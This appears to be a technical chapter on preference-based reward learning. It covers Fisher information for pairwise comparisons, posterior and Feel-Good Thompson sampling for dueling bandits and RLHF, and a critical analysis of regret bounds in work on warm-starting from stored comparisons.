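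Shen and colleagues found experimental support for combining the two factors. They trained reward models on answers from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models in place of human labellers, and compared eight rules for selecting pairs. A rule that maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix performed better and more consistently than one that selects the pairs closest to 50%. Jayasinghe and colleagues, by contrast, got their best rankings at low to moderate noise by choosing pairs with the most uncertain outcome. This is probably because every item in their model has a separate score, so all feature differences have the same length, and only $p(1-p)$ and the learner's existing uncertainty distinguish one pair from another in the formula. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to separate the items' estimated scores gave better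 rankings.

More care can make an answer less informative. For a gap of 1, an answer's information about the gap's size is 0.20 at $\beta = 1$, rises to 0.44 at $\beta = 2.4$ and falls to 0.0045 at $\beta = 10$. The labeller at $\beta = 10$ errs about once in 22,000 answers, so the learner soon knows which option is better but has almost no evidence of how much better. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* also shows that the size of a reward difference can be learned from a labeller's mistakes. The advantage of a less careful labeller depends on what the learner already believes. More care is better if the learner's belief about the difference is centred on zero. It also helps if the learner only has to decide which of two options to deliver, since the sequential test then needs fewer answers.

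Fisher information also shows how to divide a budget between people. Suppose $m$ labellers each answer $n$ questions about a close pair. One answer carries information of about $\beta^2/4$, so the estimated gap has a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{|z|^2}{\lambda^2} + \frac{4}{n\beta^2}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets comes from ignorance and the second from carelessness. With $\lambda = \beta = 10$ and $|z| = 1$, the two terms are equal after four answers per person, and further answers from the same person can at most halve the variance. If new labellers cost nothing extra, it is best to ask each one only once. If recruiting a labeller costs as much as $c$ answers, the best number of answers per person is about $2\lambda\sqrt{c}/(\beta|z|)$, which is ten for the same labellers when $c = 25$.

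Near-ties matter much less for regret than their information content suggests. With $\beta = 1$, the learner needs about 53,000 answers to identify the better option when the gap is 0.01, but choosing the worse option in all of 10,000 rounds would add only 100 to regret. When the gap is 1, the learner needs about 6 answers, and choosing the worse option in every round would add 10,000. If each question reduces reward by 0.1 units and the gap is below about 0.05, guessing loses less reward than testing, not counting the regret during the test itself. A near-tie can still be worth asking about if the same features separate other pairs with larger gaps, because the answer then improves the learner's estimates for those pairs too.

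## Choosing which pair to compare by posterior sampling

Fisher information measures how much a learner can learn from comparing a pair, but a learner that must limit regret also needs to choose pairs that contain good options. Posterior sampling addresses both needs by choosing pairs using random draws from the learner's current beliefs. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, and Wu and Liu adapted it to dueling bandits in 2016. Their version needs a fixed list of options because it counts how often each option has beaten each other option. With feature vectors, the list can change, and each round runs as follows.

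1. The learner draws two reward vectors independently from the posterior, which is its probability distribution over $\theta$ given all the answers so far.
2. It finds the best option under each of the two vectors.
3. It asks the labeller to compare these two options.
4. It multiplies the probability of every candidate vector by the probability which that vector gave to the labeller's answer, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

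### One update by hand

Suppose the assistant from the running example considers three reward vectors possible and equally likely. It asks the labeller to compare drafts A and B, and the labeller prefers A.

| Reward vector | Value of A | Value of B | Best draft | Probability before | Chance of the answer "A" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 1.8 | 1.6 | A | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
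| (6, 1) | 2.5 | 1.6 | A | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| (2, 4) | 1.2 | 2.0 | B | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Draft C never appears in a comparison, because none of the three vectors ranks it first. The two draws lead to different drafts with probability 44% before any answer, 32% after one answer in favour of A, and 19% after a second. If they lead to the same draft, the learner can skip the question.

Exploration therefore stops automatically as the learner's beliefs narrow. If the learner gives probability $p$ to one option being the best, two independent draws lead to different options with probability at most $1 - p^2$, which is about 2% when $p$ is 0.99. A learner that kept choosing rivals at random would keep incurring regret under any convention that counts the rival's loss. When two drafts are nearly equal, the draws may disagree for a long time, but comparing A with B adds only 0.1 to the regret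 per round when $\theta$ is (4, 2) and regret averages the two losses.

*Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes the same two-draw procedure as an idealized starting point for choosing among a language model's candidate answers. Each candidate has its own score, and the learner makes few comparisons between candidates that already appear poor.

### Why the learner has to approximate

With three candidate vectors, the update is simple arithmetic. If $\theta$ can be any vector, the learner needs to draw from the density

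$$p(\theta') \propto p_0(\theta') \prod_i \sigma(\theta' \cdot z_i),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior and $z_i$ is the winning option's feature vector minus the losing one's. If the labeller gave numerical scores with normal noise and the prior were normal, the posterior would also be normal, and a computer could sample from it directly. A product of logistic functions has no such standard form, and the integral that would rescale it has no closed formula.

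One remedy is to replace the posterior with a normal distribution centred at its peak, whose covariance is the inverse of the sum of the prior's precision and the Fisher information collected so far. This takes little computation but can be inaccurate when there are few answers. Another is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a trial vector a small step towards higher posterior probability and adds random noise. After enough steps, the vector behaves almost like a draw from the posterior. Every full step uses all the stored answers, so a draw takes more computation as the data grow. A designer can also switch to a labeller model that allows exact sampling.

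Regret proofs usually assume exact draws from the posterior. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, acknowledge that approximate sampling has performed similarly in earlier work, but without a theoretical guarantee.

### Learning from whole trajectories

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) considers a different setting, in which the labeller compares two trajectories and the learner doesn't know how its actions change the state. Each posterior draw therefore contains transition probabilities as well as a reward for every state-action pair. The learner computes the best policy for each of two draws, runs both policies and asks the labeller which trajectory was better.

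The labeller's answer doesn't show which steps made the difference, and working this out is the credit assignment problem. Novoseller and colleagues describe a trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair, and fit rewards to the answers by Bayesian linear regression. Suppose the winning trajectory visits three state-action pairs 0, 1 and 2 times and the losing one visits them 2, 1 and 0 times, so the difference is (−2, 0, 2). If a win counts as 1/2 and the regularisation weight is 1, the estimated rewards after this one comparison are (−0.11, 0, 0.11). The middle pair gets no credit because both trajectories visited it equally often. The comparison is consistent with either a good third pair or a bad first pair, so the regression divides the credit evenly between them until other comparisons separate them. The learner then draws rewards from a normal distribution around the estimate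 with covariance $\rho^2 V_n^{-1}$, so the draws vary most in the directions where the confidence ellipsoid is longest.

The regression assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is 1/2 plus the difference in their total reward. This response curve never flattens, so the factor $1/\kappa$ disappears from the analysis. However, the assumption can hold only if no two trajectories differ by more than 1/2 in total reward.

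With finite numbers of states $|\mathcal S|$ and actions $|\mathcal A|$ and trajectories of $H$ steps, the Bayesian regret of both policies over $T$ comparisons grows at the asymptotic rate

$$|\mathcal S|\sqrt{2\,|\mathcal A|\,H\,T\ln|\mathcal A|}.$$

The proof also requires a known bound on the size of the reward vector, and the result holds with probability $1-\delta$. The proof uses Russo and Van Roy's information ratio, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information the round provides about which policy is best. For one of the two policies, this ratio is eventually at most $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/2$. The total information can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the best policy, which is at most $|\mathcal S|H\ln|\mathcal A|$ because there are $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|H}$ deterministic policies. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that policy's regret is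 at most the square root of the product of $T$, the ratio and the total information. Doubling this bound to cover both policies gives the rate.

The usual ellipsoid argument does not transfer easily, because the learner incurs regret on both trajectories but learns only from the difference between them. If both draws produce the same bad policy, the learner can incur large regret while learning almost nothing. Novoseller and colleagues first prove that both policies converge to the best one. They then bound the information ratio against a rival policy drawn from a fixed distribution, and extend the bound to a rival whose distribution is still converging. Because the proof relies on this convergence, the guarantee is only asymptotic.

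For 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the rate is about $127\sqrt{T}$. Two policies together can lose at most 1 per round on this scale, so the rate is lower than the largest possible total loss, $T$, only after about 16,000 comparisons. Even then, the learner may not have reached the rate, because the result is asymptotic.

The simulations gave more encouraging results. They covered a small navigation problem called RiverSwim, random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed an earlier method that explores through random actions, and was competitive with posterior sampling that uses the numerical rewards. In RiverSwim, the learner can settle for a small nearby reward and miss a larger one. Most versions did better there with a labeller of care 1 than with one of care 1,000, probably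 because occasional wrong answers helped the learner leave the small reward. Versions that replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes often did best, although they have no complete regret proof.

### General value functions

Counting visits is impractical when there are millions of states. Feng and Fu instead sample from a class of action-value functions, which give the expected future reward of each action in each state. Their learner draws one function per episode and compares the resulting policy with the previous episode's policy. Since each policy takes part in two comparisons, the total regret is at most about twice that of the new policies alone.

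The proof uses the fact that, under a correct prior, the drawn function has the same distribution as the true one given the answers so far. The value that the drawn function predicts for its own policy therefore equals, on average, the best achievable value. Bayesian regret then reduces to how much the drawn function overestimates that policy's value.

This overestimate is a sum of Bellman errors. A Bellman error is the mismatch between the value a function gives to a step and the reward for that step plus the value it gives to the next one. The Bellman eluder dimension $d_{BE}$ measures how long a sequence of situations can be if, at each new situation, some function has small errors on all the earlier ones and a large error on the new one. When the dimension is small, large errors must be rare. The elliptical potential lemma has the same role for linear rewards, and for linear value functions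 $d_{BE}$ is about the number of features, up to logarithms. The resulting bound is of order

$$\frac{H}{\kappa}\sqrt{d_{BE}\,T\ln\mathcal N},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the function class. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true function and is closed under the Bellman equation, and the main analysis takes the transition probabilities as known.

The paper understates the constant $1/\kappa$ in its bound. It gives $1/\kappa = 2$ for the logistic curve, but the slope of that curve never exceeds 1/4, so $1/\kappa$ is at least 4. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, total rewards over $H$ steps can differ by up to $H$, so $1/\kappa$ is about 22,000 when $H = 10$. The bound is then about 11,000 times larger than the paper's value of $\kappa$ implies.

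A more serious problem is that the proof applies a lemma about directly labelled functions to each step separately, although the labeller judges only whole trajectories. Suppose every reward at the first step rises by 0.1 and every reward at the second step falls by 0.1. Every trajectory's total reward stays the same, so the probabilities of the labeller's answers do too, but the true value function at the second step has shifted by 0.1. This shift can't be detected from any number of answers, whereas the lemma would imply that it can. The shift doesn't change which policy is best, so the theorem may still be true, but the published proof does not seem to establish it.

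Feng and Fu also point out that their bound can become linear in $T$ for finite classes. Their analysis enlarges the class to include averages over possible posteriors, and there may be as many posteriors as there are sequences of $T$ answers, so $\ln\mathcal N$ can grow in proportion to $T$. They suggest working to a fixed precision to avoid this. In their simulation, with 15 state-action pairs and an approximate posterior, the regret per episode fell to about zero.

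### Adding optimism for the worst case

Both guarantees average regret over the prior, and this average can be small even when regret under one model is large. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with numerical rewards. There are two actions and $M$ equally likely reward models. The first action is worth 0.5 under every model. The second is worth 1 under the true model and at most 0.4 under all the others. Until the learner draws the true model, it chooses the first action, whose reward doesn't distinguish between the models. Its regret is therefore at least $0.5\,T(1-1/M)^T$, which is 184 when $M$ and $T$ are both 1,000. This case adds at most 0.5 to the Bayesian regret, because the model has a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000. Drawing twice per round, as in a duel, only halves the wait for the true model.

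For a single draw, the loss in a round can be split into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (\text{overestimate of the chosen option}) - (\text{overestimate of the best achievable value}).$$

In the example, the learner predicts the value of the first action perfectly, so the first part is 0. But it estimates the best achievable value as 0.5 when it is really 1, so the second part is −0.5 and the loss is 0.5. The data can correct the first part, because it concerns an option the learner has tried, but may never correct the second.

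Zhang proposes Feel-Good Thompson Sampling, which gives extra posterior weight to models that predict a high best value. With a weight of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the example, the odds in favour of the true model double about every 44 rounds. The learner will probably have drawn the true model after about 160 rounds, compared with about 690 for plain Thompson sampling.

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapted the method to comparisons. Each of the two draws has its own posterior,

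$$p(\theta') \propto p_0(\theta') \prod_i \sigma(\theta' \cdot z_i)^{\eta}\, \exp\left(\mu \max_x \theta' \cdot (x - x'_i)\right),$$

where $x'_i$ is the option that the other draw chose in round $i$ and $\mu$ sets the strength of the optimism. The exponent $\eta$ is 1/4 in the theorem, so each answer counts as only a quarter of an answer.

Subtracting $x'_i$ makes the optimism term match the way loss arises in a duel, and is also why the two draws must be independent. A drawn vector and the option it selects depend on each other, which makes the prediction error hard to bound. Decoupling replaces this error with squared errors under independent draws, with a penalty proportional to $d$, and the likelihood keeps the squared errors small. The optimism term for one draw involves only that draw's vector and the other draw's option. These are independent given the past, so the same argument applies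 to the optimism term.

If $\theta$ has length at most $S$, feature vectors have length at most 1 and the prior's logarithm isn't too steep, the expected regret for every such $\theta$ is at most $10e^{S}d\sqrt{T}$ times a factor that grows like $\ln T$. With $S = 1$, $d = 10$, $T = 10{,}000$ and a uniform prior, this bound is about 257,000, although the regret can't exceed 20,000. The bound is smaller than the largest possible regret only after about 4.5 million rounds. Since scores can differ by up to $2S$, the factor $e^S$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. This is smaller than the $1/\kappa$ in many bounds but still exponential in the scale of the rewards.

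In simulations with 32 options, 5 to 15 features and 2,500 rounds, Li and colleagues (2024) found that their learner had much lower regret than three optimistic methods, even after tuning those methods. Surprisingly, the learner also did well with $\mu = 0$, which is plain posterior sampling. The simulations used random feature vectors, so they probably contained no trap like the one in Zhang's example. They show that sampling can work well in ordinary conditions, but provide little evidence about whether the optimism term protects the learner as intended.

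A bound on expected regret also permits occasional runs with very large regret. By Markov's inequality, a bound that holds in 95% of runs could be 20 times as large as the expected-regret bound. For numerical rewards, *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2026) replaces this factor with an added term of order $\sqrt{T}\ln(1/\delta)$. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that term is about 300 before constants. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons.

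### How optimistic methods differ

An optimistic method chooses the pair with a confidence set instead of random draws. Zhang and colleagues first take the option that looks best under the best-fitting reward function. They then pick the rival with the highest score, which is its estimated value plus twice the largest gain on the first option that any plausible reward function gives it. Suppose drafts A, B and C have estimated values of 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6, and the largest plausible gains on A are 0.1 for B and 0.7 for C. B then scores 1.8 and C scores 2.0, so the learner compares A with C. It makes this comparison because the answer will improve its estimates, even though C cannot be the best draft under any plausible reward function. Posterior sampling would rarely choose C here.

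With probability $1-\delta$, the confidence set contains the true reward function, so the regret bound holds for every reward function in the class and requires no prior. The bound by Li and colleagues (2024) still contains the exponential factor that Zhang and colleagues removed from the leading term of their bound.

Calculating the possible gain can take a lot of computation. With linear rewards and an ellipsoid, it is $\rho\,u(z)$, which is easy to calculate, but with a neural network the learner has to search all plausible networks for every possible rival. A method that scores every pair also becomes slow when there are many options. 1,000 drafts form about 500,000 pairs, whereas posterior sampling evaluates 1,000 drafts under each of two sampled vectors.

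Posterior sampling instead needs computation to draw samples, and the Feel-Good term adds to it. The term takes a maximum over all the options in every past round, so with 1,000 drafts per round and 10,000 past rounds, a full Langevin step has to evaluate 10 million scores. Li and colleagues (2026) also analyse a variant that is optimistic only about the current round's options, which would avoid most of this computation, but again only for numerical rewards.

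*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls the worst case in another way, by adapting an older analysis of linear posterior sampling, which shows that each draw is optimistic with at least some constant probability. According to Zhang, earlier worst-case bounds for linear posterior sampling grew like $d^{3/2}$ instead of $d$, which is a factor of 10 larger when $d$ is 100. For reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes several hybrids of sampling and optimism whose bounds hold even for the hardest environments.

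A learner may need neither a posterior nor an optimism bonus under a different objective. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies an objective that penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. The best penalised policy still chooses at random, so a learner that always trusts its current estimate keeps trying different options. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from the earlier bound and proves that regret grows no faster than a power of $\log T$. The bound still contains the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$, which is about 110,000 at $\eta = 5$, and $\eta$ now increases as the penalty weakens. The regret is measured against the best penalised policy, so the result doesn't bound the regret used elsewhere in this section.

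### What happens when the labeller is wrong

None of the three posterior-sampling bounds has a term for a labeller's knowledgeability $\lambda$. Novoseller et al., Feng and Fu, and Li et al. (2024) each use one reward function both to generate the answers and to measure regret, so $\lambda$ is infinite in all three.

Care affects the bounds indirectly. In the linear model, halving the slope of the response curve doubles the regret bound in the original reward units. In the bound by Li and colleagues (2024), the learner estimates $\beta\theta$ instead of $\theta$ when the labeller has care $\beta$, so the leading factor becomes $e^{\beta|\theta|}/\beta$. More care therefore improves the guarantee only until $\beta|\theta| = 1$, where this factor is smallest.

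If the labeller judges by a different vector $\vartheta$, the posterior narrows around $\beta\vartheta$, just as the confidence ellipsoid does. Both draws then eventually select the same option, the labeller's favourite, and the learner stops exploring even if another option is better. The bounds apply only to regret measured by $\vartheta$.

A posterior that allows for the labeller's ignorance has the opposite problem. Suppose the learner has a flat prior and already knows that the labeller rates A above B by 0.1, with $|z| = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. Each draw of $\theta$ still favours B with probability 16%, so the two draws disagree in 27% of rounds, however many answers the learner collects. The learner would keep asking this labeller about the pair after their answers had stopped being informative, unless a separate rule told it when to stop.

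## Starting from comparisons that were collected earlier

A learner can't remove all its uncertainty about $\theta$ by repeatedly querying one fallible labeller, unless it also receives another kind of information, such as a user's numerical scores. Developers often have both, because they keep comparisons from earlier projects and run a live system that collects scores from a user, or from a reward model that stands in for one. Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) designed warmPref-PS, or preference-warmed posterior sampling, for this setting. The learner uses the stored comparisons to form its starting belief and then learns only from scores, so it makes no new queries. The method is sensible and did well in simulations, but the regret bound published with it fails in simple cases.

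### The informed prior

The learner has $N$ stored comparisons from one labeller. It is also given the labeller's knowledgeability $\lambda$ and care $\beta$. The two options in each stored pair were drawn independently at random from the $K$ available options. The procedure has three steps.

1. The learner starts from a normal prior over $\theta$ and updates it on the stored comparisons. The result is the informed prior.
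2. In each round, it draws one reward vector from its current posterior and delivers the option that is best under that vector.
3. It observes the option's score, which is the true value plus normal noise, and updates the posterior.

Suppose the assistant again considers the reward vectors (4, 2), (6, 1) and (2, 4) equally likely, and has one stored comparison in which a labeller who knew $\theta$ preferred A to B. The informed prior is then the distribution calculated by hand earlier, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, so the assistant has an 80% chance of delivering A in the first round. If the user then scores A at 1.9 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.43 and 0.18. The score also gives the assistant some information about the absolute level of reward, which comparisons can't provide.

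If the labeller's knowledge is limited, the update has to account for the fact that all $N$ answers come from the same $\vartheta$. With $z_n$ as the winner's feature vector minus the loser's, the probability of the answers is

$$P(\text{answers} \mid \theta) = \int \prod_{n=1}^{N} \sigma(\beta\,\vartheta \cdot z_n)\; p(\vartheta \mid \theta)\, d\vartheta.$$

The update that Agnihotri and colleagues print instead multiplies $N$ separate probabilities given $\theta$. This is correct only if the labeller knows $\theta$ or if a different person gave each answer. With one labeller, it treats errors caused by not knowing $\theta$ as if they averaged out over repeated answers, as careless errors do. For a gap of 0.1, a feature difference of length 1 and $\lambda = \beta = 10$, a learner using the printed update would typically be almost certain after 101 answers, although one labeller's majority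 verdict is wrong about 16% of the time.

The practical version of the algorithm avoids this mistake by estimating $\theta$ and a single $\vartheta$ together. Its loss function is

$$\tfrac12\sum_s (R_s - \theta \cdot x_s)^2 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,\vartheta \cdot z_n}\right) + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}|\theta - \vartheta|^2 + \tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0),$$

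where $R_s$ is the score of the option $x_s$ delivered in round $s$, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the prior's mean and covariance. The stored comparisons affect only $\vartheta$ directly. The third term then pulls $\theta$ towards $\vartheta$, strongly if $\lambda$ is large and hardly at all if it is small.

Minimising this loss gives a single estimate, but posterior sampling needs random draws, so the learner perturbs the loss in every round. It adds noise to the scores, drops each stored comparison with probability 1/2, shifts the last two terms at random, and uses the $\theta$ that minimises the perturbed loss as its draw. (The logarithmic term in the published perturbed loss has the wrong sign.) Hao and colleagues used a similar method, Bayesian bootstrapping, in their earlier work on demonstrations. In a two-dimensional test, its regret was very close to that of a learner with a nearly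 exact posterior.

### Information sets

If old data rule out most of the options, the learner should have lower regret in the live phase. Hao and colleagues made this precise with an information set $U$, a list of options that depends only on the stored data and contains the best option with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. If $k$ is the expected number of options on the list and $C$ bounds the expected difference between the best and worst option's values, their theorem for posterior sampling is

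$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le \sqrt{T\,k\left(\ln k + \varepsilon \ln\tfrac{K}{\varepsilon}\right)} + C\,T\varepsilon.$$

The proof adapts the information-ratio argument used for Dueling Posterior Sampling. Posterior sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. The expected loss in a round is therefore the sum, over all options, of that probability times the option's expected value if it is the best minus its expected value overall.

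For the options in $U$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the square of this sum by $|U|$ times the information the round provides about which option is best. The total information is at most the initial uncertainty about the best option, which is at most $\ln k + \varepsilon\ln(K/\varepsilon)$. The options outside $U$ have total probability at most $\varepsilon$ on average, and they contribute the last term.

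Earlier bounds of this type had the same structure, but with a factor of $K$ in place of the first $k$, so stored data could reduce only the logarithm. With 1,000 options and a list of ten that certainly includes the best, the bound without stored data is $83\sqrt{T}$. Reducing only the logarithm lowers it to $48\sqrt{T}$, while the new theorem gives $4.8\sqrt{T}$. The learner doesn't have to construct the list, because $U$ appears only in the proof.

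The theorem needs two small repairs when rewards are normally distributed. The constant in the inequality relating loss to information is suited to rewards in an interval of length 1. With a standard normal prior and standard normal noise, the main term can be up to twice as large. The proof also applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction when bounding the last term. This is harmless if the range of rewards is bounded, but for normal rewards $C$ has to grow like $\sqrt{\ln(K/\varepsilon)}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

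For demonstrations, Hao and colleagues let $U$ contain every option that the expert chose at least once. A careful, knowledgeable expert who chooses from all $K$ options will nearly always choose the best one, so $U$ shrinks towards a single option as $\beta$ and $\lambda$ grow. With ten options, 100 rounds, 100 demonstrations, perfect knowledge and $\beta = 200$, their formulas bound the average size of $U$ by 1.6 and the regret by 31, compared with a regret bound of 48 without demonstrations.

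### The bound for stored comparisons

Agnihotri and colleagues apply the theorem to a set $U$ that contains every option that won at least one stored comparison, plus every option that never appears in the data. To state their result, let

$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{\ln(T\beta)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt{d}\,T)}}{\lambda},$$

and let $\mu_{\min}$ be the probability of drawing the least common option when forming a pair. They claim that $U$ misses the best option with probability at most

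$$f_1 = \left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(\ell - (K-1)w)}}\right)^{N} + (1 - \mu_{\min})^{2N} + \frac{1}{T}$$

and that its expected size is at most

$$f_2 = \min\left(K,\; (Kw)^2 + \frac{NK}{T\beta}\left(1 + e^{Kw - \beta\ell}\right)^{-N} + \frac{2}{T}\right).$$

Their Theorem 4.6 then states that the Bayesian regret is at most

$$\sqrt{T f_2\left(\ln f_2 + f_1\ln\tfrac{K}{f_1}\right)} + 2\sqrt{2\ln K}\;T f_1.$$

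Care affects the bound mainly through $w$, which falls roughly as $1/\beta$. Knowledgeability appears only in $\ell$. The number of stored comparisons $N$ is an exponent in the first two terms of $f_1$ and makes them small. It also appears in the middle term of $f_2$, which is usually negligible.

In most of their simulations, $K = 10$, $d = 4$, $T = 100$, $N = 20$, $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 100$, and each option is equally likely to appear in a pair. Then $w$ is 0.69 and $(Kw)^2$ is 48, so $f_2$ stays at its upper limit of 10. The value of $f_1$ is 0.025. The main term is 49.5 and the last term is 10.6, so the bound is about 60. Without stored data, $U$ can simply contain all ten options, and the same theorem gives $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or about 48. Using the stored comparisons therefore makes the guarantee worse at the paper's own settings. (If the ten values were independent standard normal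 numbers, delivering a random option every time would lose about 154.)

| Care $\beta$ | $f_2$ | Main term | Last term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 49.5 | 10.6 | 60.1 |
| 30 | 7.1 | 38.9 | 10.6 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| no stored data | 10 | 48.0 | 0 | 48.0 |

The stored data lower $f_2$ only when $\beta$ exceeds about 25. At $\beta = 30$ the bound is still slightly above 48. Doubling the stored data to 40 comparisons reduces it to 42.5.

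### Testing the bound on a perfect labeller

The value of $f_2$ at $\beta = 100$ can't be right. If any stored comparison is between two different options, at least one option has won, so $U$ must contain at least one option on average. At $\beta = 101$ the quantity under the square root is negative, so the bound is meaningless.

The cause is easiest to see with a perfect labeller, for whom $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are infinite. When the file contains many random pairs, the second-worst option will eventually be compared with the worst and win. Every option except the worst therefore enters $U$, so the size of $U$ approaches $K - 1$, whereas the printed $f_2$ approaches $2/T$.

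The appendix to the same paper also uses the set of options that have never lost, including those that never appear. With a perfect labeller, this set shrinks to the best option alone. The table gives the expected sizes for ten options and random pairs, and the regret bound that each size implies over 100 rounds. If options compared only with themselves count as absent, both sets always contain the best option when the labeller is perfect, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.

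| Stored comparisons | Won at least once: size | Regret bound | Never lost: size | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 38 | 2.9 | 17 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 44 | 1.2 | 4 |
| unlimited | 9 | 44 | 1 | 0 |

With the set used in Theorem 4.6, going from 20 to 100 comparisons makes the guarantee worse. A careless labeller would spread the wins more evenly, so with 20 stored comparisons the set contains at least 7.3 options on average for any labeller. The printed value of 7.1 at $\beta = 30$ is therefore slightly too low. The appendix derives another first term for $f_2$, $K\min(1, w^2/2)$, which gives a size of only 2.4 at the paper's default settings.

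The error is in the step from demonstrations to comparisons. To show that poor options rarely win, the proof replaces a poor option's actual opponent with the best option. This works for an expert who chooses from all $K$ options, because the best option is always available. But in a random pair, the opponent may be even worse than the poor option. The formula in Hao and colleagues also includes a 1 for the best option itself, which the new $f_2$ lacks.

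The formula for $f_1$ has similar problems. Its proof treats the best option as if it took part in every stored comparison, but with ten options, only 18% of random pairs match it with a different option. The sign of the term $(K-1)w$ also makes the best option more likely to win as the number of options increases. For a labeller with $\beta = 0.1$, whose answers are close to coin tosses, the first term of $f_1$ gives a probability of about 2 in 100 billion that the best option loses all its comparisons. The actual probability with 20 stored comparisons is roughly 12%.

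The same term makes the bound almost independent of the labeller's knowledgeability, $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ from 100 to 1 at the default settings leaves the bound at 60.1, even though at $\lambda = 1$ the labeller's error in each weight is as large as the spread of a standard normal prior.

### How many stored comparisons are enough

Agnihotri and colleagues also give the number of comparisons needed to reduce the information set to only the best option when the labeller knows $\theta$. Their Corollary 4.3 gives this count for two options, but as discussed earlier, the count is too small, growing like $1/(\beta\Delta)$ instead of $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$.

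Their Theorem 4.2 extends the count to $K$ options. If $q$ is the two-option count for the hardest pair, with a stricter error probability, it requires

$$N > \frac{\ln K + (q - 1)\ln\ln K}{\mu_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

The theorem inherits the mistake in $q$. It also requires more comparisons than necessary because its proof finds the expected number of draws needed to collect $q$ answers on every pair and then applies Markov's inequality, which introduces a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. With a perfect labeller, ten equally common options and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, one answer per pair is enough. The theorem requires about 4,600 comparisons in this case, but a direct calculation shows that 337 are enough for all 45 pairs to appear with 95% probability.

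This slack can compensate for the missing factor of $1/(\beta\Delta)$ when the gaps are moderate, but not when options are very close. With $\beta\Delta = 0.001$ for the closest pair, the theorem requires about 14 million comparisons spread over 45 pairs, while a majority vote on that pair alone needs about 11 million answers to reach 95% accuracy.

### What remains of the guarantee

The general theorem on information sets holds with the two repairs for normal rewards. Agnihotri and colleagues misplace a bracket when they quote it, but Theorem 4.6 uses the correct form. They are also right that in the extreme case, with a perfect labeller and enough random pairs, only the best option has never lost a comparison, so regret is close to zero.

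The never-lost set doesn't work for labellers who make mistakes. Suppose a labeller prefers the best option to any other with probability 95%. After 100 random comparisons among ten options, there is a 60% chance that the best one has lost at least once, and after 500 it almost certainly has. More data therefore make the set less reliable, so it can't replace the set in Theorem 4.6.

A designer can instead construct a valid set from the informed prior by drawing many reward vectors, counting how often each option comes out best, and keeping the smallest set of options that covers, say, 99% of the draws. If that set contains three of ten options, the repaired theorem gives a regret bound of about 26 over 100 rounds, or up to 45 with the larger constant for normal rewards. The bound holds only if the prior, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are right, and it can be calculated only after the data has been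 collected, so a designer can't use it to decide in advance how many comparisons to buy.

Labellers' limited knowledge also limits how much stored comparisons can help, however many there are. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.1 and $\lambda = 10$, a typical labeller's complete answers leave the learner only 88% sure which option is better. That lowers the initial uncertainty in the regret bound from 0.69 to 0.37, which reduces the bound by only 27%. Scores from the live phase have to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

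The learner also needs some information about how much the old data can mislead it. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data*, study stored numerical rewards that may follow a different distribution from the live ones. They show that without a useful upper limit on this difference, no policy can outperform UCB, the classical optimistic method, which uses no stored data. In warmPref-PS, $\lambda$ serves as such a limit, although it describes only the typical size of the labeller's errors.

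The 2024 paper appears to have no published correction or reply. Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), lists the corresponding chapter as submitted to the journal TMLR. A later conference paper, *Learning Across the Gap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports tight regret bounds for the same combination of stored preferences and live rewards. It also reports them for the reverse case, in which stored rewards help a learner that receives live comparisons. For a designer who needs a proven rate, these bounds are a better starting point than Theorem 4.6.

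### Simulated savings

Agnihotri and colleagues simulated the bootstrapped version of warmPref-PS on synthetic data. They compared it with two forms of posterior sampling that ignore the stored comparisons, and with a hybrid of direct preference optimization (DPO) that fits a policy to the comparisons and then tries random options in 16% of the live rounds. They report that regret fell by 25 to 50% with only five stored comparisons from a labeller who was only moderately careful ($\beta = 5$). Regret fell further as $N$, $\beta$ or $\lambda$ increased.

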